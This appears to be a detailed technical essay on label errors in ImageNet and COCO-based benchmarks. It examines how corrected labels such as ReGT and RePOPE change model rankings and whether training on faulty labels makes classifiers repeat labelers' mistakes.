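The choice of images made GPT-4o's score likely to rise under both readings. The review covered only images where GPT-4o had disagreed with the labels, so it could raise the model's score much more than lower it. Where GPT-4o had agreed with a wrong label, the label stayed, even if another model had been right. The review is good evidence that the first labels contained errors, but a poor basis for comparing GPT-4o with models that did not get the same review.

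The distinction matters for later versions of ReGT. Volkov and colleagues have begun a verification phase in which annotators revisit the images with suggestions from multimodal language models instead of OpenCLIP and OWLv2. They expect only minor changes, and they list as a limitation that model predictions may influence annotators. Even small changes could affect comparisons between multimodal language models and other classifiers if their scores are close.

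### A test without this problem

The cleanest design draws images at random and has people label them without suggestions from a model. Random sampling includes labeling errors that every model repeats as well as those that one model caught. To cope with 1,000 classes, annotators could first describe the objects in their own words and then look up matching classes in the WordNet hierarchy. The experts' review of unflagged images came close to this design, but the experts saw only the original label and one model's alternative.

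Such a study would take a lot of reviewers' time. If about 6% of images are correctable, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 300. At 67 seconds per image, each reviewer would need 93 hours, and naming a class from scratch takes longer than choosing between two. With 300 correctable images, the difference between two models would have a margin of error of about seven points, assuming that exactly one model is right on 40% of those images. A sample of this size could confirm a lead like ResNet-18's 16 points over NASNet-large, but not the small differences among the deeper ResNets.

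Researchers could instead keep the suggestions and treat all the models alike, as Shankar and colleagues did when their experts judged the top predictions of all 72 models in their comparison. The rules for doubtful cases also matter. TensorFlow distributes a set of multi-label annotations and recommends that users leave out its problematic images and count its unclear labels as correct, so that a model does not lose points where the reviewers could not decide.

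A cheaper check on the 2021 result would be to repeat the flagging with a different network, such as NASNet-large, and have workers judge its proposals. NASNet-large would score 100% by construction, so it would have to be left out of the comparison. If ResNet-18 still beat ResNet-152 by a wide margin on the new correctable set, ResNet-18's resemblance to the original flagging model could not be the reason.

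## Whether model size or training on ImageNet labels explains the effect

Northcutt and colleagues argued that their reversal occurred because larger networks had fitted the label errors more closely. But all 34 of their models had trained on ImageNet's original labels, so their data cannot show whether size matters by itself or whether any network trained on those labels learns their quirks. Two 2026 studies from the Czech Technical University compared such classifiers with models that had learned to recognize objects from other data, some of them hundreds of times larger.

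### Seven annotators and 50,000 images

To produce ReGT, Volkov and colleagues recruited and trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50, including dog enthusiasts and car buffs but no wildlife experts. The researchers sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, typically about seven per group, so that annotators saw easily confused classes together. Before labeling, annotators looked through the images of each class and wrote a definition that matched them. For example, WordNet's "ear, spike, capitulum" refers to the spike of a grain plant, but most of the images show corn.

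Annotators then drew boxes around the objects that stood out at first glance and gave each object every class that fit, so a woolen cardigan was labeled both "cardigan" and "wool". They worked with suggestions from other models, discussed above, on screen. To check consistency, the researchers gave several annotators the same images without telling them.

About 12% of the original labels in the validation set turned out to be wrong. A third of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

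| Valid labels in ReGT | Original label is among them | Original label is not among them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 images | 2,763 images |
| Several | 15,279 images | 1,387 images |
| None | – | 1,886 images |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 images, the 12%. For 4,150 of them, annotators rejected the original label and found at least one other that fits. One picture, labeled "pier", shows a suspension bridge. Another, labeled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake. The researchers confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

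These 4,150 images resemble the correctable set of 2021, but they come from a review of the whole validation set. The counts may change a little as annotators verify their work. The dataset's page, *ReImageNet*, lists 4.7% of images as having no valid class, not 3.8%.

### Ten models under both sets of labels

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images with a valid label. The models differ in how they assign an image to one of the 1,000 classes.

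EVA-02, EfficientNetV2 and EfficientNet-L2 (the Noisy Student network from the ReaL study) are supervised models trained on ImageNet's labels. DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images, but the researchers used ImageNet's labels to turn it into a classifier. For each test image, they found the 11 training images with the most similar DINOv3 representations and used the most common label among them as the prediction.

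The three SigLIP models are vision-language models. They compare an image with a set of short texts for each class, such as "a photo of a pier", and choose the class with the closest match. GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are multimodal language models. They generate a free-form name for the main object, and a separate program finds the ImageNet class whose name is closest in meaning.

In the table, "errors removed" is the gain in accuracy divided by the model's error rate on the original labels. The last column covers the 2,763 images where annotators replaced the original label with a single different label.

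| Model | Original labels | ReGT | Gain in points | Errors removed | Rank, original → ReGT | Accuracy where one label replaced the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 | 19% | 8 → 8 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 | 21% | 9 → 9 | 45.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 | 18% | 10 → 10 | 45.9% |
| SigLIP | 84.87% | 87.86% | 2.99 | 20% | 7 → 6 | 43.7% |
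| SigLIP 2 | 85.82% | 88.43% | 2.61 | 18% | 6 → 4 | 43.0% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 | 17% | 4 → 3 | 42.6% |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 | 9% | 5 → 7 | 35.9% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 | 9% | 3 → 5 | 36.7% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 | 7% | 2 → 2 | 36.3% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 | 1% | 1 → 1 | 35.6% |

The four classifiers that use ImageNet's labels gain the least from the new labels. They also do worst where annotators replaced the original label, scoring 36% or 37% against 43% to 46% for the others. The groups rank in the same order where annotators rejected the original label and found several valid ones. There, the four classifiers score 29% to 32%, the SigLIP models 35% to 37%, and the multimodal language models 40% to 44%.

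EVA-02 still ranks first overall because most original labels are right. It leads GPT-5.4 by 16 points on images where annotators kept the original label and trails by about 10.5 points where they rejected it. Under the crossing-point formula from the 2021 study, GPT-5.4 would come out ahead only if annotators rejected about 60% of the labels, and they rejected 8.6%.

All the rank changes are among models with similar scores. Both SigLIP 2 models overtake EfficientNetV2, which falls from third to fifth, as it did in the March study of 625 classes. On the original labels, EfficientNetV2 leads SigLIP 2 giant by 0.33 points, or about 160 images. But on the 28,685 images where the original label is the only valid one, SigLIP 2 giant gets about 125 more right. EfficientNetV2's lead must therefore come from the other images, where it can match the original label only by choosing it from several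 valid ones or by predicting a label that annotators rejected.

### A loss that is partly built in

The last column of the table exaggerates the contrast because the images were chosen so that any prediction that matches the original label counts as an error, as in the correctable set of 2021. Even a good model that had never seen the original labels would lose points wherever the rejected label is an easy mistake, as with the two snakes.

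Models that match the original labels about equally often can still differ on images whose labels were rejected. SigLIP 2 giant leads DINOv3 by no more than 0.25 points on the original labels, but it scores 42.6% on images where one label replaced the original, compared with 35.9% for DINOv3. If high accuracy on the original labels were the whole explanation, the two models should score about equally on these images.

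Weaker models also have more errors for the new labels to remove. GPT-5.4 has more than three times as many errors on the original labels as EVA-02. This probably explains why the multimodal language models gain about twice as many points as the vision-language models, since the new labels remove a similar share of each group's errors, between 17% and 21%. The number of original errors doesn't explain the results of the classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP 2 giant start with nearly the same error rate, but the new labels remove 9% of EfficientNetV2's errors and 17% of SigLIP 2 giant's.

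### Several right answers

Accepting several answers can also raise a score even when the original label is valid. Based on the accuracies for each group of images, at least a quarter of GPT-5.4's gain comes from images where the original label is valid but the model named another valid object. The true share is probably much higher. Still, part of this gain reflects ImageNet's labeling habits, since a supervised model may have learned which of several objects ImageNet tends to name.

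An image with more valid labels is not necessarily easier to classify, because images with many labels tend to show cluttered scenes. GPT-5.4 is right on 77.9% of images with one valid label and 79.0% of those with six or more, and EVA-02 is right on 91.5% and 92.3%.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter measure than accepting any valid first guess. If an image has three valid labels, for example, it counts how many of them are among the model's top three guesses. The paper found large differences among 315 models trained on ImageNet in how well they rank several valid labels, and the looser measure hides these differences.

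Volkov and colleagues also ran two tests with one right answer per picture. They cut the photographs into 38,628 pieces, each containing exactly one annotated object and as much of its surroundings as possible. SigLIP 2 giant scored 78.9% on these and EVA-02 scored 77.8%, so EVA-02 no longer ranked first. However, supervised models train on whole photographs, so cropping may hurt them for reasons unrelated to labels.

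The other test used 323 images with several valid labels, of which annotators marked only one as dominant. Gemma 4 named the dominant label on 82% of them, GPT-5.4 on 80%, EVA-02 on 74% and EfficientNetV2 on 63%. Qwen3-VL named it on 68%, so not all the multimodal language models did better than EVA-02. Because the sample is small, each figure has a margin of error of four to five points.

The clearest evidence still comes from the 2,763 images whose original label was replaced with a single new one. Except for images in a few interchangeable classes, each has only one correct label, so lenient scoring cannot explain the gap between the groups.

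### Class names

Models that answer in words can recognize an object and still fail to produce ImageNet's name for it. In the March study, Kisel and colleagues had GPT-4o classify images both freely and from a list of all 1,000 class names. The list raised its accuracy by about five points under either set of labels, from 70.9% to 76.4% on the original labels and from 77.6% to 82.4% on ReGT. GPT-5.4 and the other multimodal language models in the August study all answered freely, so their scores probably understate what they recognize. But since the difference is similar under both sets of labels, it has little effect on the gain.

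Class names can also favor these models. The researchers rewrote some names to fit the pictures, changing "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret", for example. This helps a model that reads the name but makes no difference to one that learned the class from ImageNet's training pictures.

The gap can be large, as it is in the weasel family. An expert relabeled the images in four of the family's classes, and 47 of them had a wrong original label but a valid alternative. SigLIP 2 giant classified 89% of these correctly, GPT-4o 74%, and EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2 57%. The new names probably explain some of this difference, but they cannot explain the whole pattern, because Qwen3-VL was given the same names and classified only 43% correctly.

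### How often the error is the rejected label

As in the 2021 study, a model can also score low on these images by naming a third class. The most direct evidence would therefore be how often a model's wrong answer is the rejected label. Neither 2026 paper reports this figure, and the August results are not detailed enough to calculate it.

The March results are. Kisel and colleagues list the share of images on which each model is right under both sets of labels. A model can be right under the original labels and wrong under ReGT only if it repeats a rejected label, so

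share of images with a repeated rejected label = (accuracy on original labels) − (share right under both).

Images with no valid class do not affect the result, because the March study counts every answer to them as correct. For EVA-02, the result is 90.13% − 84.37% = 5.76% of 31,250 images, or 1,800 images. Annotators had replaced the original label with another on 2,972 images, so EVA-02 repeated the rejected label on 61% of them.

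The March study also includes three multimodal language models that the August study lacks: LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3.5 and PaliGemma 2. It tests DINOv3 with ImageNet's labels, as before, and tests a smaller version of DINOv3 by comparing images with class names. The table's last column excludes third-class answers, as did the earlier comparison of ResNet-18 with larger networks.

| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Repeated the rejected label | Gave a valid label | Gave a third class | Rejected label as a share of the first two |
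|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 14% | 29% | 57% | 32% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 27% | 38% | 35% | 42% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 29% | 40% | 31% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 38% | 38% | 24% | 50% |
| DINOv3, class names | 81.0% | 44% | 36% | 20% | 55% |
| SigLIP | 82.4% | 43% | 37% | 19% | 54% |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.3% | 46% | 36% | 18% | 56% |
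| SigLIP 2 giant | 84.1% | 48% | 34% | 18% | 58% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 54% | 28% | 18% | 65% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 85.3% | 55% | 28% | 17% | 66% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 58% | 29% | 13% | 66% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 61% | 28% | 11% | 68% |

When EVA-02 is wrong on these images, it gives the rejected label 84% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o. The supervised models' low scores therefore come mostly from agreeing with the original labels.

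However, the share in the last column also rises with accuracy among the models that never used ImageNet's labels, from 32% for PaliGemma 2 to 58% for SigLIP 2 giant. Many rejected labels are understandable mistakes, and a model needs some skill to make them. Captions on the web may also contain the same mistakes as the search results that ImageNet's labels came from.

Some of the rejected labels may even have been right, since annotators changed many of their own corrections in the second pass with GPT-4o's answers. We can therefore conclude little from the size of these shares alone. Kisel and colleagues' finding that the other models "do not overfit" the labels goes too far if it is taken to mean that these models rarely repeat them.

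SigLIP 2 giant and DINOv3 with ImageNet's labels are again useful to compare because their accuracies on the original labels are almost identical in the March study. DINOv3 repeated about 180 more rejected labels than SigLIP 2 and gave about 180 fewer valid ones. Its accuracy on ReGT is 1.5 points lower, 85.6% against 87.1%. Access to ImageNet's labels therefore appears to have given DINOv3 about 1.5 points of accuracy that it loses when the labels improve. Some of this gap may come from the suggestions that annotators saw, which favor models like SigLIP.

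### The same network with and without the labels

Comparing DINOv3 with SigLIP 2 cannot rule out model size as the explanation, because this version of DINOv3 is the larger model, with seven billion parameters. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using each vision-language model to classify images in two ways. The first method compares each image with the class names. The second ignores the names and gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbors in ImageNet's training set. Both methods use the same image representations, but only the second uses ImageNet's training labels.

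They scored both methods on the original labels and on a cleaner subset, the roughly 73% of validation images on which earlier re-annotations agreed.

| Network | Original labels: class names → neighbors | Cleaner subset: class names → neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 giant | 85.09% → 86.61% | 92.98% → 93.06% |
| OpenCLIP | 84.56% → 85.64% | 93.37% → 93.10% |

With neighbors, SigLIP 2 giant matches the original label on about 760 more images. Only about 30 of these are in the cleaner subset, so nearly all of the gain comes from the quarter of images whose labels are disputed. OpenCLIP gains about 540 matches overall but loses about 100 on the cleaner subset. A real improvement in recognition should have appeared on the cleaner subset too, although its images are easier and leave less room for improvement.

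The researchers chose the number of neighbors that scored best on the original labels, which slightly favors the second method. SigLIP 2 giant gained 1.5 points with nine neighbors and would have gained 1.1 with five. The labels can also genuinely improve a weaker model. CLIP, from 2021, gained 3.4 points on the original labels and 2.3 on the cleaner subset.

### What remains of the argument from size

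Parameter counts do not predict which models gain from the new labels. Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters, almost 800 times as many as EVA-02, yet it gains 6.09 points while EVA-02 gains 0.05. If size alone made models fit labeling quirks, Qwen3-VL should have gained much less.

This comparison is weaker than the models' total sizes suggest, because most of Qwen3-VL's parameters process language. The part that processes images is a version of SigLIP 2 with about 400 million parameters, not much larger than EVA-02. InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision are a better test of the effect of this part's size, because it has six billion parameters in InternVL3.5 and about 400 million in LLaVA-OneVision. Both models give the rejected label in 42% of the cases where they give either that label or a valid one.

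SigLIP 2 also allows a comparison within one family, between the smaller version used in Qwen3-VL and a giant version whose image encoder has about a billion parameters. In the August study, the giant's lead over the smaller version shrinks from 0.92 points on the original labels to 0.56 on ReGT, which is the direction the capacity explanation predicts. But on the 4,150 images with rejected labels, the smaller version is right on only 29 more than the giant, which could be chance.

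Exposure to ImageNet's labels predicts the results much better than model size does. EfficientNetV2 has about 200 million parameters and DINOv3 has seven billion, but when both use ImageNet's labels to classify, their shares of rejected labels are 66% and 65%. The main uncertainty is which models count as unexposed. OpenAI does not disclose its models' training data, and any training data taken from the web may include some of ImageNet's images and labels.

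Among networks trained on ImageNet's labels, larger ones may still fit the quirks more closely. Comparing two versions of SigLIP 2 would not reveal this effect if it occurs only in networks trained on those labels. The 2026 studies include no supervised model in two sizes with the same design and training, but the five PyTorch ResNets from the 2021 study would allow that comparison. Their predictions and the ReGT labels are public, so anyone could count how often each ResNet repeats a rejected label without training a model or labeling more images.

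## What in training makes a model reproduce its labelers' errors

Models trained on ImageNet's labels repeat rejected labels more often than models that were not, and size alone does not explain the difference. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues proposed three possible causes but did not determine which was responsible. Larger models may fit the errors in their training labels more closely, and similar errors recur in the test set. Researchers may have chosen designs and settings by their validation scores, which favors models that predict the faulty labels well. Or larger models may lose more accuracy whenever the test labels follow a different rule from the training labels, as corrected labels do.

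### When a wrong label is the best guess

Training pushes a network to match how often each label occurs. Suppose that a share qₖ of the images that look alike to a network carries label k, and that the network gives this label probability pₖ. The usual training loss is

loss = −(sum of qₖ × log pₖ over all labels k),

which is smallest when every pₖ equals qₖ. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, use this to explain why a network trained on single labels still gives high probabilities to several objects. The network's first guess is then the most frequent label, whether or not it is correct.

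Now suppose that these images all show class j, but a share q of them are mislabeled i and the rest are labeled j. A model that always answers i matches a share q of the original labels, and one that always answers j matches 1 − q. If q is above one half, the best predictor of the original labels always answers i and matches none of the corrected labels, while always answering j would match all of them.

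Errors are rarely that common across a whole class. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 416 training images labeled "horned viper" show a sidewinder, the same confusion that the 2026 annotators found in the validation set. An average class has about 1,280 training images, so perhaps a quarter of the sidewinders are mislabeled. If a network can detect only that a picture shows a sidewinder, predicting "sidewinder" still matches the training label most often. But if most sidewinders pictured with some detail, such as a particular background, are labeled "horned viper", a network that can detect this detail matches more training labels by predicting "horned viper" for those pictures. This is the most plausible way for capacity to matter, because a larger network may detect subtler details.

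### Networks that copy the error rate

Real networks do not always act like the best predictor. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted the pictures in CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, and changed the labels of 30% of the cats to "object". They then trained a network until it fit every training label. On new pictures, it classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects, whereas the best predictor would have classified every cat as an animal. The changed labels left its predictions for other animals largely unaffected, even though the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

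Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, had already worked out what such copying does to a test score. If a share ε of a class carries one particular wrong label in both the training and the test set, and the network gives that label equally often, then

accuracy on original labels = (1 − ε)² + ε².

The first term covers images where the network and the label are both right, and the second covers images where both are wrong. The formula assumes that the network has enough capacity to fit all its training labels and that its errors are spread randomly across images.

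The next table applies this to 100 hypothetical test images of one snake species, some of which are mislabeled as another species. The training labels have the same error rate.

| What the model does | 30 labels wrong: matches original | 30 labels wrong: matches corrected | 70 labels wrong: matches original | 70 labels wrong: matches corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the true species | 70 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
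| Always gives the most common label | 70 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Copies the error rate | 58 | 70 | 58 | 30 |

Repeating a labeling error raises a model's accuracy on the original labels only if most similar images have that error. If fewer than half do, a model that makes the error as often as the labelers did is less accurate on both the original and corrected labels than a model that always predicts the correct class.

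But on the mislabeled images alone, even copying that lowers the overall score resembles the 2021 result. If 30 labels are wrong, the model that copies the error rate repeats about nine of them, while the other two models repeat none. The correctable set therefore can't show why NASNet-large repeated more wrong labels than ResNet-18. Repeating them may have raised NASNet-large's overall score, or it may have lowered the score by less than the model's better recognition raised it.

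Random errors do not carry over to new images in this way. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random label and trained 20 networks that differed only in their starting values. All 20 reproduced the training labels almost perfectly. On new pictures, their accuracy stayed near chance and they disagreed with one another, whereas networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed.

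Memorizing random labels takes capacity. The network width needed rose roughly with the 0.4th power of the number of images, so twice as many images required about a third more width. But memorizing random errors in the training labels doesn't make a network more likely to match random errors in a test set. EVA-02 predicted the original label on 61% of the images whose label the March 2026 annotators replaced. Memorized random errors can't explain that much agreement when there are 1,000 classes, so it must come from regular errors in the labels or from confusions that people and models share.

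### Training for longer

*Are we done with ImageNet?* contains the closest thing to a controlled test. Beyer and colleagues trained three ResNets of different depths for 90, 270 and 900 epochs (passes through the training set). They expected long training to do harm because of a 2017 finding by Arpit and colleagues. As Chen and colleagues summarize that finding, networks learn simple patterns first and gradually memorize the remaining examples, including those with wrong labels.

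The researchers also tried two remedies. To clean the training set, they split it into ten parts and predicted the labels of each part with a BiT-L trained on the other nine. They then dropped the roughly 10% of images whose labels didn't match the predictions. The other remedy was a sigmoid loss. Under the usual loss, the probabilities of all classes must add up to one. A sigmoid loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a network can give both "monitor" and "desk" a high probability.

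| Network and training | Top-1, 90 epochs | Top-1, 270 | Top-1, 900 | ReaL, 90 epochs | ReaL, 270 | ReaL, 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.0% | 76.9% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-101, standard | 77.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 78.0% | 78.3% | 77.1% | 84.1% | 83.8% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-50, both remedies | 76.6% | 78.2% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
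| ResNet-101, both remedies | 78.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 84.3% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-152, both remedies | 78.7% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 84.6% | 85.2% | 84.5% |

With standard training, going from 90 to 900 epochs lowered ReaL accuracy by 0.9 points for ResNet-50 and 1.8 points for ResNet-152. The remedies more than reversed these drops. Since the architectures and test labels stayed the same, this is good evidence that faults in the training labels lower accuracy, and that they lower it more when training is longer.

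The decline had two phases. Between 90 and 270 epochs, ResNet-152 gained 0.3 points on the original labels and lost 0.3 on ReaL. ResNet-101 changed in the same directions by smaller amounts. A network should show this pattern if it learns errors common enough to raise its score on the original labels. But each figure is the median of only three runs, so changes this small could be due to chance. Between 270 and 900 epochs, all three networks lost at least a point on both sets of labels. That looks more like the networks were memorizing stray errors or copying errors that were in the minority.

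The two deeper networks lost more accuracy than ResNet-50, but they did so under both sets of labels. Over the whole period, ReaL accuracy fell by 0.8 or 0.9 points more than top-1 accuracy in all three networks, so the deeper networks' larger loss does not show that they learned more of the labelers' habits. ResNet-152 stayed ahead of ResNet-50 throughout, although its ReaL lead shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7.

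At 900 epochs, the two remedies together raised ReaL accuracy by 2.5 points in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and by 2.2 in ResNet-152. ResNet-152, the largest network, should have gained the most if faulty labels had held it back the most. Cleaning alone did help the deeper networks slightly more, by 2.1 points compared with 1.7 for ResNet-50. The experiment did not include ResNet-18, the network that stood out in 2021.

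### What larger networks memorize

Feldman and Zhang studied memorization in 2020 with a score for each training image:

memorization score = (chance that a network gives the image's label if it trained on the image) − (chance that it gives this label if it did not).

Feldman argued that some memorization is necessary for the best accuracy on new images. *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2022) explains that a correctly labeled example of a very rare kind is statistically indistinguishable from a labeling error. A network that ignored every exception would therefore also miss the rare cases. Feldman and Zhang later identified test images that a network classified correctly largely because it had memorized particular training images.

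In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (2023), Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues measured how the score changes with network size. For each size, they trained networks on 400 random subsets, each containing 70% of the training images. For every image, they could then compare networks trained with it to networks trained without it.

Larger networks do not always memorize more. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the average memorization score rose with depth up to 20 layers, then fell slightly between 20 and 110. By 20 layers, the networks fit almost all their training labels, and greater depth mainly improved predictions on images left out of training. On ImageNet, the average score rose with network size across five MobileNets, none of which fit its training labels completely.

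The average hides large differences between images. The score rose with depth for between 18% and 30% of CIFAR-100 images, depending on how large an increase had to be to count. Lukasik and colleagues found that many of these images were mislabeled or fit more than one label, so a person would probably not have chosen the dataset's label.

This is evidence against the claim that larger networks reproduce labeling errors. Once networks fit nearly all their training labels, an image's score can rise only if networks that never saw the image become less likely to give its label. For some of these images, the score was still rising with depth at that stage, so deeper networks that had not trained on such an image were less likely than shallower ones to give it the doubtful label.

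The score is also low for regular errors, even when a network has learned them well. Suppose a network trained on a mislabeled picture of a black stork always repeats the label "white stork", while a network that did not see the picture gives that label 5% of the time. The score is then 0.95. But if domestic ferrets usually carry the label "black-footed ferret", a network might give that label to a ferret picture it has not seen 90% of the time, and the score would be only 0.1. The study is thus evidence against the idea that stray errors make larger networks worse on new images, but it does not test whether larger networks learn regular errors better.

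Lukasik and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a small network on a larger network's probabilities instead of the labels. Distillation reduced memorization and improved accuracy on new images. With a 110-layer network distilled into a 32-layer one, 97% of the images with reduced memorization were ones whose memorization score normally rises with depth. Many of these images' labels were therefore probably faulty, which again suggests that errors in training labels do harm.

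### Training on better labels

If models reproduce labelers' errors because they were trained on faulty labels, training on better labels should raise their accuracy, most of all when they are scored on corrected test labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang removed up to about 10% of ImageNet's training images, all flagged by confident learning as likely mislabeled, and retrained two networks from scratch. This raised ResNet-18's top-1 accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points and ResNet-50's by 0.5 to 1.2 points, compared with removing the same number of images at random. The larger network seems to have benefited more, but they trained ResNet-50 only once at each setting. They also scored both networks on the original labels, so the experiment can't show whether either network reproduced fewer of the labelers' errors.

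Removing images whose labels differ from a trained model's predictions has another weakness. A model that has learned a consistent labeling error will repeat it even on images that are labeled correctly. In the example where 70 of 100 snakes carry the wrong name, the model would predict that name for all of them, and the filter would remove the 30 correctly labeled images. This kind of cleaning can reinforce consistent errors while removing random ones.

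Yun and colleagues replaced the training labels instead. Networks usually train on random crops of each photograph, and the team estimated that 8% of these crops contain no part of the labeled object. A crop from a picture labeled "ox" may show only a barn. The team used EfficientNet-L2, the Noisy Student network, to predict classes for each region of every training image, then labeled each crop with the classes predicted there. They also retrained ResNet-50 on the training set that Beyer and colleagues had cleaned.

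| ResNet-50's training labels | Top-1 accuracy | ReaL accuracy | Accuracy on Shankar and colleagues' expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 83.6% | 85.3% |
| Original, disputed images removed | 78.1% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| Several labels per crop | 78.9% | 85.0% | 86.1% |

Removing the disputed images improved accuracy only on the original labels, as one would expect if the filter kept regular errors and removed exceptions to them. But this result did not hold in Beyer and colleagues' own 270-epoch runs, where the same cleaning raised ResNet-50's ReaL accuracy by 0.8 points.

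The new labels raised accuracy on all three tests, so the original training labels had probably limited the network's accuracy. But top-1 and ReaL accuracy rose by the same 1.4 points. If the network had stopped fitting quirks specific to ImageNet's labels, it should have gained less on the original labels than on ReaL. EfficientNet-L2 had itself trained on ImageNet's labels, so the new labels probably contained many of the same regular errors. It had also trained on a large collection of other images, which may explain part of the gain. That extra training was not enough to raise accuracy when Yun and colleagues used EfficientNet-L2 to choose one label for each whole image. ResNet-50 then reached 77.5%, the same as with the original labels.

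The equal gains are also evidence against the mismatch between training and test labels being the main problem. Labels that name several objects are closer to ReaL's labeling rule than the original labels are. If the mismatch were the main problem, training on these multi-object labels should have raised ReaL accuracy more than top-1 accuracy. This evidence is not decisive, because EfficientNet-L2's labels differ from those of human raters.

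The new labels helped deeper ResNets more, raising top-1 accuracy by 0.8 points for ResNet-18, 1.4 for ResNet-50 and 2.6 for ResNet-101. This could be because larger networks fit the original labels' faults more closely, or because they can learn more from EfficientNet-L2. In another family of networks, EfficientNet, the four sizes tested gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points, with no clear trend by size.

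### Settings chosen by validation score

The tests on new photographs can't show whether researchers favored designs that learn labeling habits well. NASNet-large's designers searched for its architecture on CIFAR-10, so it is not a clear example of such selection.

The training runs in *Are we done with ImageNet?* include a small example of how the choice of labels can change which training length scores better. Training ResNet-152 for 270 epochs instead of 90 raises its top-1 accuracy on the original labels from 78.0% to 78.3%, but lowers its ReaL accuracy from 84.1% to 83.8%. The better training length for ResNet-101 also depends on the labels, though the margins are even smaller. ResNet-50 scores higher with 270 epochs on both sets of labels.

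Choosing the setting by the original labels would thus lower ResNet-152's ReaL accuracy by about 0.3 points, or roughly 140 images. Researchers make many such choices for each model, and the losses could add up if most of the choices have a similar effect. But the validation score only gives researchers a reason to keep one trained network over another. Any tendencies ResNet-152 acquired between 90 and 270 epochs came from its training labels.

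## What corrected labels do to rankings in other vision datasets

If larger models generally fit labeling errors more closely, they should also rank lower when researchers correct the labels in other datasets. Test sets derived from ImageNet are a poor check because, as Volkov and colleagues showed, they inherit its labeling errors. The CIFAR-10 comparison is also weak evidence because it used only 18 images. Better evidence comes from other tasks, especially from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects from 80 classes.

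### Yes-or-no questions about COCO images

The POPE benchmark tests whether multimodal language models report objects that are not in an image. It has six questions about each of 500 COCO photographs, such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" According to COCO's labels, the answer is "yes" to three and "no" to three. POPE's three versions share the "yes" questions but use different absent objects in the "no" questions.

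For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images and agree on each answer. Of the 1,500 "yes" labels, 139 (9.3%) were wrong, often because the picture showed something similar, such as a scooter instead of a motorcycle. Another 207 were ambiguous. The "no" labels were more accurate, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), a study of how to rank such models, also reports from its own audit that nearly one in ten POPE questions had a wrong or ambiguous label.

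Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. POPE ranks models by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of the objects present that it confirms):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table shows three model families, with scores averaged over POPE's three versions. The number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

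| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels | Rank of 17, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% | 91.1% | 4 → 12 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 1 → 10 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 43.7% | 86.9% | 92.1% | 15 → 7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% | 94.1% | 12 → 2 |
| Ovis2-1B | 48.7% | 88.8% | 92.2% | 9 → 6 |
| Ovis2-2B | 49.3% | 89.4% | 91.8% | 6 → 9 |
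| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% | 94.2% | 3 → 1 |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 2 → 3 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% | 92.9% | 14 → 4 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 40.7% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 16 → 8 |

On average, InternVL2.5-8B and 26B drop to 12th and 10th place, in the lower half of the ranking, though Neuhaus and Hein write that they drop to the bottom. The changes look dramatic partly because only 1.4 points separated first from 12th place in the original scores.

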